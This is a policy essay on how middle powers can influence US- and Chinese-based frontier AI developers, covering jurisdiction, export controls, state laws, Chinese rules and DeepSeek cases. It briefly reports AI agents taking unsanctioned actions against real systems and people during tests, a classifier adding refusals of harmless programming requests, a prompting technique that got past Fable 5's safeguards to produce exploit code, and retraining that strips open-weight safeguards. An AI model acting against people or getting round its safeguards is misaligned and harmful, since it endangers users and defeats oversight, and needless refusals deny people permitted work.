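# How middle powers can hold frontier AI companies to norms when the companies are based in the United States and China

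## What a home state can do to an AI company that other states cannot

General-purpose AI models are programs that can do many different tasks, from writing code to summarising a patient's file. Companies train them on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and other firms build them into their own products. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models at the time. Nearly all frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, but hospitals, banks and ministries in most other countries use their models too.

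Middle powers want AI developers to follow certain norms, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, reporting serious incidents and letting outsiders check their claims. How far they can insist on these norms depends first on where a company's people, buildings and machines are, because a government's legal power to command the company is strongest there.

### The developers in late 2026

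In late November, four American companies led the Intelligence Index, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 65 points, followed by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. All four companies have their headquarters in California, so the state government as well as the federal one can legislate for them at home.

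China has more major AI developers than the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* names the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and the start-ups DeepSeek and Zhipu as the main builders, and Gul's (2026) *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A foreign regulator therefore has more companies to deal with in China, and has to keep track of which ones matter as the group changes.

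Whether the Chinese companies count as frontier developers depends on how close to the leading models they must be. 80,000 Hours puts their best models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, and Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reads the past year's evaluations in much the same way. The gap appears smaller in the Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes between rival answers. The leading American model was only 2.7 percent ahead there in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Even if the longer estimates are right, a capability that worries other governments in an American model is likely to appear in a Chinese one within a year.

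Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. Companies train and run models on chips called GPUs. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries.

### Home states, host states and middle powers

A company's home state is the one where it has its headquarters. That state can reach the company's people, premises and assets directly. A host state is any other state where the company sells its models, people use them or they have effects. The same country can be a home state for one company and a host state for another, as the United States is for Anthropic and DeepSeek.

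*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that "currently hosts no frontier developer" but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. It uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026.

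France and Canada narrowly count as middle powers for now, though one large training run could change that for either country. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is below the threshold. Britain is hard to classify for a different reason, since Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to a Californian group. Schwab and colleagues include the UK among their middle powers, though it has more AI company staff and premises in its jurisdiction than most of them.

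Other writers define middle powers differently. The analyst Anton Leicht, from whom Schwab and colleagues adapted the term, uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth test because it leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers in their sample. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, is mostly about Europe, Japan and South Korea because its subject is who could build an alternative to American and Chinese systems. Schwab and colleagues' wider definition better fits the question of who must govern models made by somebody else. It also counts the EU, which legislates on AI for all its members, as a middle power in its own right.

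### Making law for foreigners and enforcing it abroad

International lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, a state's power to make rules, from enforcement jurisdiction, its power to compel obedience to them through police, prosecutors and inspectors. A government may have the power to make rules for a company based abroad but lack the power to enforce them.

The leading case on the difference between applying a law to acts abroad and enforcing it there was decided in 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish one on the high seas the year before, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* put in at Istanbul, the Turkish authorities prosecuted its French watch officer. France objected, but the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey by the casting vote of the Court's president. The Court held that a state has wide freedom to apply its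 own law to acts abroad, but that without a rule permitting it, the state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could put the officer on trial because he had sailed into its port.

*Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, treats that judgment's bar on enforcement abroad as uncontroversial and still good law. The freedom to legislate that the judgment recognised has narrowed, because states now expect a government to have a sufficient connection to the conduct it regulates. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by European and Chinese lawyers, concludes that online, too, a state needs such a connection to regulate foreign conduct and the other state's consent to enforce its rules on foreign soil.

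Under the territorial principle, a state has a connection to conduct that begins or ends on its soil. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its nationals wherever they are, and Kamminga notes that this includes companies. Under the effects principle, a state may also regulate what foreigners do abroad if the effects at home are substantial.

An AI company's home state can usually invoke both territory and nationality, and it can act on both where the company is based. A host state that wants to regulate a training run in another country must rely mainly on the effects principle, which is less settled than the other two. American judges stated the principle in a 1945 case about the aluminium trade, and the EU has since relied on it in antitrust cases involving Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Some scholars question its use outside economic law. Nobody has fixed how large the effect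 must be, and van Benthem and colleagues worry that in cyberspace "everything can be argued to affect almost everything else".

States also resist claims of jurisdiction that they think excessive. In 1982 the United States barred foreign firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it penalised foreign firms for dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated. Other governments protested and passed "blocking statutes" against the measures, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement, as Kamminga recounts. If the United States could not enforce such rules against its allies, a middle power legislating for Californian laboratories should expect at least as much trouble.

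### The powers on each side

A home state can make a developer apply for a licence, send inspectors into its offices, subpoena its records, prosecute its executives, order it to stop a training run and bar it from serving foreigners. International law leaves a state free to take all these powers at home, but it has them only if its own statutes grant them, and often they do not. In November 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories were still only proposals in California.

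Washington already uses export controls, which are rules on which foreigners may receive a good, technology or service. In June 2026 a federal directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. No host state has an instrument that can take a model away from all its users.

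American export rules also apply outside the United States. They cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build abroad with American technology. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has also tightened the terms on which data centres may provide computing power to Chinese companies, many of which had been renting it elsewhere in Asia. These rules work because the foreign companies they affect need American technology. A middle power with a scarce product of its own could in principle impose similar rules.

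A host state can act mostly within its own borders. It can refuse a model entry or attach conditions to it, fine the company and collect from its assets in the country, order network operators to block the service, and decline to buy the company's products. The United States used this last power as a host state in the autumn of 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and exclude them from procurement. DeepSeek lost some customers, but the order gave American officials no access to the company's offices in Hangzhou. The order also didn't cover private buyers, and Global Times points out that Microsoft had already put a DeepSeek model on its own cloud platform.

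A state can set conditions of entry that concern conduct abroad. One of Kamminga's examples is an American statute that bans the import of fish caught with methods that kill or injure more ocean mammals than American standards allow. Kamminga adds that the ban's fit with world trade rules is unclear. The United States does not have to send inspectors aboard foreign trawlers to apply the ban. But a fishing company can keep its methods if it sells elsewhere, so the ban's influence depends on how much the company values the American market. Market-access conditions for AI models, which a developer must meet before or while it offers a model in a territory, work the same way, and a developer can likewise avoid them by staying out of that territory.

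### One model from California to Seoul

Suppose an American company trains a model in California. Its staff test and use it internally for some weeks. The company then offers it to customers through a data centre in Ireland, and a hospital in Seoul uses it to summarise patient records.

| Stage | What happens | Who can reach the company directly | Where the host states stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model acquires its capabilities in California | The United States and California | South Korea and the EU can write rules about training, but cannot inspect the run or stop it |
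| Internal use | Staff and automated agents run the model inside the company | The United States and California | A state that suffers harm can open a case, but needs American help to get records or suspects |
| Release | The company serves the model from Ireland | The United States; Ireland and the EU for the data centre and for sales in the EU; South Korea for sales and assets in South Korea | They can set conditions, fine, block or refuse entry |
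| Use | The hospital in Seoul runs patient records through the model | South Korea for the company's service and assets there; the United States can still cut off supply | South Korea can also order the hospital to stop, but cannot make the company retrain the model |

The top row matters most because a model gets its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. Users also can't see the full range of a model's capabilities from one application. The hospital's doctors learn how well the model summarises a file, but not whether it could also help someone break into a power grid. South Korea can regulate the hospital in detail, but the model's safety depends on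 decisions made months earlier by a company that the country "cannot license or tax".

However, AI companies sometimes train models outside their home state. When a Chinese company rents computing power in another Asian country, the government there could legally inspect the data centre or halt the training run. Few middle powers have tried to use this authority, and the company can move its training to another country.

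Internal use of a model no longer looks like a private matter for the developer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests; the institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If the model in the example did this to a computer network in Seoul, South Korea would have a good claim to jurisdiction because the act took effect on its territory. But the logs, the engineers and the model that its prosecutors needed would still be in California. Turkey would have had the same problem if the *Lotus* had sailed home to Marseille instead of going on to Constantinople.

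Host states gain more power over a company when it releases a model. The EU's AI Act ties most of a developer's duties to the moment it first places a model on the Union market. The Irish data centre also gives Irish authorities something to inspect or switch off, but their power is limited because the company can serve its customers from another country. Cloud providers may also split one task among servers in several states, some of which have little interest in what the servers do. Van Benthem and colleagues see the law shifting its focus to where the results appear for this reason, which in this case favours South Korea over Ireland.

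South Korea has full jurisdiction over the hospital itself. Brookings expects buyers in settings such as hospitals to care which country's law governs a system's operator, and the June directive shows why they might. A similar order would leave the doctors in Seoul without their software, and the South Korean government would have no say in it.

A home state has less control over an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Most Chinese developers release their best models this way, according to 80,000 Hours. If the hospital ran such a model on its own machines, South Korea would have the whole system on its territory and no foreign government could turn it off. But nobody, including the developer and the Chinese government, could recall the copies that others had downloaded.

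### Ways to reach the early stages

A middle power that wants a say in training and internal use has to get there through something or someone it can reach. Governments have these channels to choose from:

- They can press Washington to use its direct power over the American developers, or to share what it learns from them.
- They can take the same request to Beijing for the Chinese ones.
- The EU can make duties on testing and documentation the price of selling a model in its market.
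- Any single middle power can turn its own statutes, regulators, courts and parliamentary inquiries on what a company does or owns in the country.
- A government can make an agreement with a company, for instance to let a public institute test a model before release.
- Several governments can pool their markets, their scarce supplies such as chip-making machines, and the cost of developing models of their own, so that a developer loses more by refusing them.
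- States can also set up a joint board to oversee the developers, with whatever access the home states and the companies consent to.

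## Going through Washington

The United States can command American developers directly, so a middle power can ask Washington to get what it wants from them. It might ask American officials to hold back a dangerous model, or to share what they learn from testing one. Since June 2026, many governments have also wanted an assurance that Washington won't cut them off from models they already use.

Governments making such requests used to have little US policy to build on, because the Trump administration opposed regulating AI companies at all. But between April and July 2026, the administration began to decide who could use particular models.

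### The first limits on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. It found flaws in the operating system OpenBSD that had survived 27 years of expert testing, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Because attackers could use such a model to break into systems, Anthropic kept it off the open market and gave it to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their code before rivals released similar models.

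At first the programme admitted only American participants, and foreign diplomats complained to Kerry about this (*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). Germany's central bank called publicly for European access. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with the country's central bank and payments operator, and a Singaporean minister told parliament on 5 May that his government had no direct access and shouldn't count on getting early access to future models. But even in these first weeks, foreign authorities were not all asking for the same thing. The Swiss financial regulator warned that broad, uncontrolled availability of such models would itself be a "systemic risk".

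Anthropic proposed giving about 120 organisations access to Claude Mythos, but the White House blocked the plan, citing national security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to ORF Middle East. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) calls close collaboration with the US government among others. Most of the partners ran software whose failure could affect over 100 million people. The countries were friendly to the United States and included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Anthropic also offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s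 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### A voluntary framework for vetting models

Also on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs several departments to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The administration reportedly cut the maximum from 90 days to 30 after lobbying.

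The order offers other countries very little. It is meant to protect American systems, including those of rural hospitals and community banks, and does not mention allies. The test for covered models considers only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make it a covered model. Nobody can enforce the order in court. Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

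### The order of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway, under a different law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence without first making a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. The company shut both models down for all users the same day, and the Associated Press had reported the shutdown by 10:30 p.m. (*Anthropic says it has taken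 its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Much of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic, which is not a neutral party. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it in a particular way. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

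Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It tested other models on the same material and found that less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the order deprived defenders in allied countries of a tool while leaving attackers about as well equipped as before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of new frontier models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

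The legal basis was thin as well. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had for years told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. The law firm also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a licence for every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

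The government changed course without a court ruling. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

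### The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of this at the same time. It had shown its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to the White House before release, and on 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed them with Lutnick. The administration asked for a limited release. OpenAI complied, although Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). When the preview opened on 26 June, customers needed US government clearance to use the models (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI released them to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the country's leadership (Fortune, 2026).

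Accounts differ on how voluntary the limits were. OpenAI described them as a response to a request. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, writes that the government "barred" the release, and elsewhere that it appeared to strong-arm the company. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models in an evening, so a request was probably enough. Either way, the effect was the same for a hospital in Seoul waiting for GPT-5.6.

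### What the episode meant for allies

European politicians reacted quickly to the order, which many described as a kill switch that Washington could use against them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, spoke of "another wake-up call", and politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders called for Europe to have its own AI (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

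An analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that description. It argues that officials wanted to address a safety problem and that export control was probably the only legal tool available. The order restricted foreigners because that is how export control works. Americans also lost access to the models, which would be odd if the measure were aimed at Europe.

The IAPP reading fits the facts better, but it isn't very reassuring for allies. The tool applied equally to a German power company and a Chinese intelligence service. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it within days, and Kerry, who once ran the Commerce Department, faults the administration for "blindsiding allies and key trade partners". American organisations that defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, and the exemption covered their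 foreign employees. Four days later Anthropic was still working with the government on when its partners abroad could have it.

The order did benefit foreign users in one way. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller program that screens requests, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic serves the same Fable 5 everywhere, so users in Seoul and Berlin also got the stronger safeguard, along with more refusals of harmless programming requests. This shows that Washington can make a developer change a model within weeks, and that the change can apply worldwide. But American officials chose the problem and decided when the fix was good enough.

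The administration has kept using export controls in this way. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on computing power rented to Chinese companies also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-linked buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the department filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chip designers in Israel, a close American ally, faced immediate disruption unless they already had approval.

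The same rule abolished a January 2025 control on exports of models' trained parameters, which had not been enforced. Foreign governments could read that control and plan around it because it was in a published regulation, but if Washington wants to restrict a model again, it may well do so by letter.

### American rules that might protect foreigners

A middle power could also benefit from rules Americans make for themselves. If a law makes a Californian company test its models more carefully, the models it sells in Canada should be safer too. Most of these rules come from individual US states.

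California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, and it does not require the victims to be Californians. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also covers internal use, which host states cannot otherwise see. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

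A foreign regulator can read the published frameworks and reports but does not receive the confidential material. The statute lets California share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients. It also exempts the reports from public-records requests. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to a million dollars per violation.

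Middle powers can use the law in two limited ways. The emergency office has to accept incident reports from the public as well as developers, so an official in Ottawa could file one. The law also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a foreign safety institute had evidence that a published claim was false, it could give that evidence to the attorney general, who would decide whether to act.

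New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law in most respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. The act also creates a dedicated oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The state's attorney general enforces the act, and foreign governments have no right to bring a case under it. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Having several such laws makes it harder for a developer to treat one state's demands as an exception, which helps foreign users even if their governments have no part in enforcement.

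A middle power might get more by approaching a US state directly. The Constitution forbids the states to make treaties and requires Congress to consent to their compacts with foreign powers, but looser arrangements have survived. California linked its carbon market to Quebec's, and when the first Trump administration sued over the agreement, a federal court ruled for California in 2020. A similar arrangement on AI incidents might let California share findings with a body such as the Canadian safety institute. It would probably require a change to SB 53's list of recipients and would certainly attract federal attention.

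The state laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A middle power that relies on disclosures made under California law could lose them in a dispute between the federal government and California.

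On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI). The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so even the American government could not sue a company for ignoring it. The external audits could still give foreign regulators the kind of evidence they lack, if the company or the White House agreed to share it.

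### Asking as a government

A middle power has so little to invoke that it mostly has to persuade Washington. The US administration prefers countries to approach it alone. Chatham House finds that it avoids inclusive, multilateral decisions on AI and favours bilateral partnerships, which often involve the developers, as in OpenAI's data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

These partnerships mostly bring investment and access. They rarely oblige the company to test or disclose anything, and they do not exempt the partner from American controls. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates too, except those for a few approved entities. A government that presses for stricter rules also risks the tariffs and visa restrictions that Washington has threatened over foreign regulation of its technology companies.

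Allies tried to ask for access together at the G7 summit in Evian, held in the week after the June order. President Macron of France brought leaders together with Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to discuss giving "trusted partners" abroad the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The controls ended two weeks later, but the known negotiations were between Anthropic and American officials, and there is no sign that the summit decided the outcome. Chatham House says that a scheme for selected countries would increase fears of a gap between those countries and the rest. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are middle powers under the wide definition but have no seat at the G7.

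The G20 includes more middle powers, but the United States held its presidency in 2026 and so had most of the control over its agenda. Britain takes over for 2027, which gives middle powers a better chance to get incident reporting or shared testing on the agenda. G20 declarations need consensus, so Washington would still have to agree to the text.

Trump has limited what any such forum can aim for. At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, he rejected international control of AI. That position would be hard to reconcile with a treaty letting foreign inspectors into American laboratories, but it leaves room for arrangements in which Washington keeps the final decision. His administration agreed to an AI dialogue with China the same week. A request to share test results or to warn allies before a cutoff has better prospects than a request for joint authority.

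### A complaint under the OECD Guidelines

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises provide a complaint procedure that does not depend on the president's goodwill. The Guidelines are recommendations on responsible business conduct that about fifty governments, including the US government, address to companies. Since a 2023 revision, they have asked companies to look for and reduce the harm that their technology may cause. Every participating government must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that receives complaints about companies.

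Trade unions and campaign groups file most of the complaints. The contact point in the country where the problem arose normally takes the case. A complaint about an American model's effects on patients in Seoul would therefore start in South Korea, whose contact point could consult its American counterpart. The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves a closer look. If it does, the contact point offers to mediate, then publishes a statement on what happened, usually with recommendations.

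The company can decline to take part, and no contact point can fine it or demand its records. Some contact points state whether a company has departed from the Guidelines, but the American one, which belongs to the State Department, does not. A complaint takes about a year when things go well, and the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. China does not take part in the system. The system's main use is to put a company's conduct on the public record under standards that its home government has endorsed, and governments can take the published statement into account when they award contracts or export credits. This may help a union or patients' group that cannot afford to sue in California.

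### Whether American interests point the same way

Kerry believes that Washington has its own reasons to treat allies better. The administration wants the world to adopt American AI and runs a programme to promote exports of everything from chips to models. But customers who fear a sudden cutoff will look elsewhere. By his count, 46 countries are already putting public money into some 135 projects to develop their own AI. Cheap Chinese models are another alternative. According to ORF Middle East, DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April, cost about a seventh as much as a leading Anthropic model.

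He supports the argument with an example from his own time in office. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed how the National Security Agency collected foreigners' communications. President Obama assured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people abroad. Kerry, then acting commerce secretary, kept raising the damage to American companies abroad, which annoyed colleagues in the White House. Over the following months the administration declassified many documents, appointed independent experts to review its surveillance, and in 2014 issued a directive that gave foreigners more safeguards.

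The precedent shows that Washington can restrain itself to protect foreigners when US companies stand to lose business. It is only partly comparable, because a different president was in office and much of the distrust remained. Foreign pressure had more effect when a court could interrupt the companies' business. The EU's highest court has since struck down two transatlantic arrangements for transferring personal data, which forced the United States to negotiate new ones.

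American companies also took the allies' side in June 2026. DW reported that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the curbs deprived defenders of their best tools while China's capabilities advanced. But the executives, like Kerry in his commercial argument, wanted foreigners to get more access sooner. Their argument is much less useful to a government that wants a model held back or a developer's claims checked. Exporters want reliable supply, and they may see a demanding safety test as another source of delay.

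Shared security is a better reason to cooperate on the norms themselves. Software made in one allied country runs in most of the others, so an attack on a German supplier can shut down its American customers. Chatham House similarly argues that if Washington keeps foreign safety institutes from testing American models, fewer experts will examine them, and the United States itself will be less prepared for a crisis such as a global financial crash.

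### Congress after the November elections

Congress could turn some of these shared interests into law. Kerry wants it to create a structure for reviewing the most advanced models, with obligations to assess risks, monitor systems and disclose basic information. Unlike the improvised decisions of 2026, a statute would let middle powers read the grounds for a cutoff in advance, and it could direct American agencies to notify allies or share test results with them.

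Foreign embassies can put such requests to members of Congress and their staff, and American companies will often be asking for part of the same thing. The Congress elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can change them when they do. That would be a good time for a middle power to ask for the provisions on notice and sharing, and to oppose any attempt to override state laws without replacing them.

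Legislation could also leave allies worse off. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the old Congress was considering, would give the Commerce Department express authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which would strengthen one of the weakest points in the department's order of 12 June. Morrison Foerster reports predictions of intense congressional oversight of export controls, but the concern is that chips will reach China. Trump could veto a bill that required him to consult foreign governments, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

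## Going through Beijing

The Chinese government can command DeepSeek or Alibaba as directly as Washington can command Anthropic, and it regulates AI services in more detail. Unlike Washington, it already makes developers test their models before release. But China wrote those rules for its own public, and they mostly don't apply abroad, so a middle power can't count on them. Most of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so a foreign government often has no service to block.

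### What China requires at home

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, it must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost every public chatbot. Several hundred services had completed the process by the end of 2025.

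A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a large sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a third set, which includes harmless questions about Chinese politics and history. This limit is meant to stop companies from blocking every delicate subject.

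The standard's list of risks starts with content that threatens state power or the socialist system, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongs and privacy violations. The standard also tells developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) conclude in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese regulators have so far treated model safety primarily as a matter of regime security.

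Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One label is visible to the user and another is in the file's metadata, where platforms can detect it.

China's main document on frontier risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which carries no penalties. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of models to make weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but leaves the details to later rules. Unlike California's SB 53, neither text requires a developer to report a dangerous incident in its own laboratory.

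The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, and the labelling rules have the same limit. A Chinese company therefore needs no assessment to launch an app only in Brazil or to run a new model internally for months. International law would allow Beijing to extend the rules to exports, because the companies are Chinese, but Beijing has not done so.

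Some effects of China's rules reach foreigners, since developers usually sell the same trained model everywhere. For example, a user in Nairobi may find a Chinese model evasive about Taiwan, but this is not the kind of protection Kenya's government wants.

### What Italy and South Korea did about DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world, and data protection authorities reacted within days. Italy's authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the app what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they trained models on it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

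On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could keep using it, and many could still open the website.

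Italy's competition authority later had more success with a narrower demand. In June 2025 it opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot can produce fabricated information. This time the company cooperated and offered to make the warnings more prominent. The authority made those commitments binding and closed the case around the end of 2025.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission reached an understanding with DeepSeek much sooner. The company appointed a representative in the country and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025, on the commission's recommendation. The commission then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. Text that people typed into the chatbot went to Volcano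 Engine, a cloud affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

DeepSeek stopped sending the typed prompts to Volcano Engine in April. It also published a privacy policy in Korean and let users keep their prompts out of training. The commission told it to have the prompts it had already transferred destroyed. The app returned to the Korean app stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after it left.

The laws in the two privacy cases are similar, so the difference between the cases probably has more to do with what the company wanted. DeepSeek had a way to return to the Korean market and took it. A regulator has little to bargain with when a company says it does not operate in the country.

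Even the Korean success was narrow. The suspension did not affect existing users or the website. It concerned how DeepSeek handled personal data, and a privacy regulator has no mandate to assess whether a model could help someone break into a power grid. The commission's findings also did not apply to the many Koreans who could use the same model without sending DeepSeek any data.

### Why a block misses an open-weight model

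A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a small program that uses them to calculate an answer. When someone uses DeepSeek's app, the company's servers do the calculation, so every question is sent to DeepSeek. A regulator can block that traffic or make the company change how it handles the data.

Users can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The weights of DeepSeek's R1, which drew wide attention in 2025, take up roughly 700 gigabytes. A company can copy them to a server with eight high-end chips, disconnect it from the internet and ask the model anything. The company needs no password or permission from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek does not learn that the copy exists. A little retraining is also enough to remove many of the model's safeguards.

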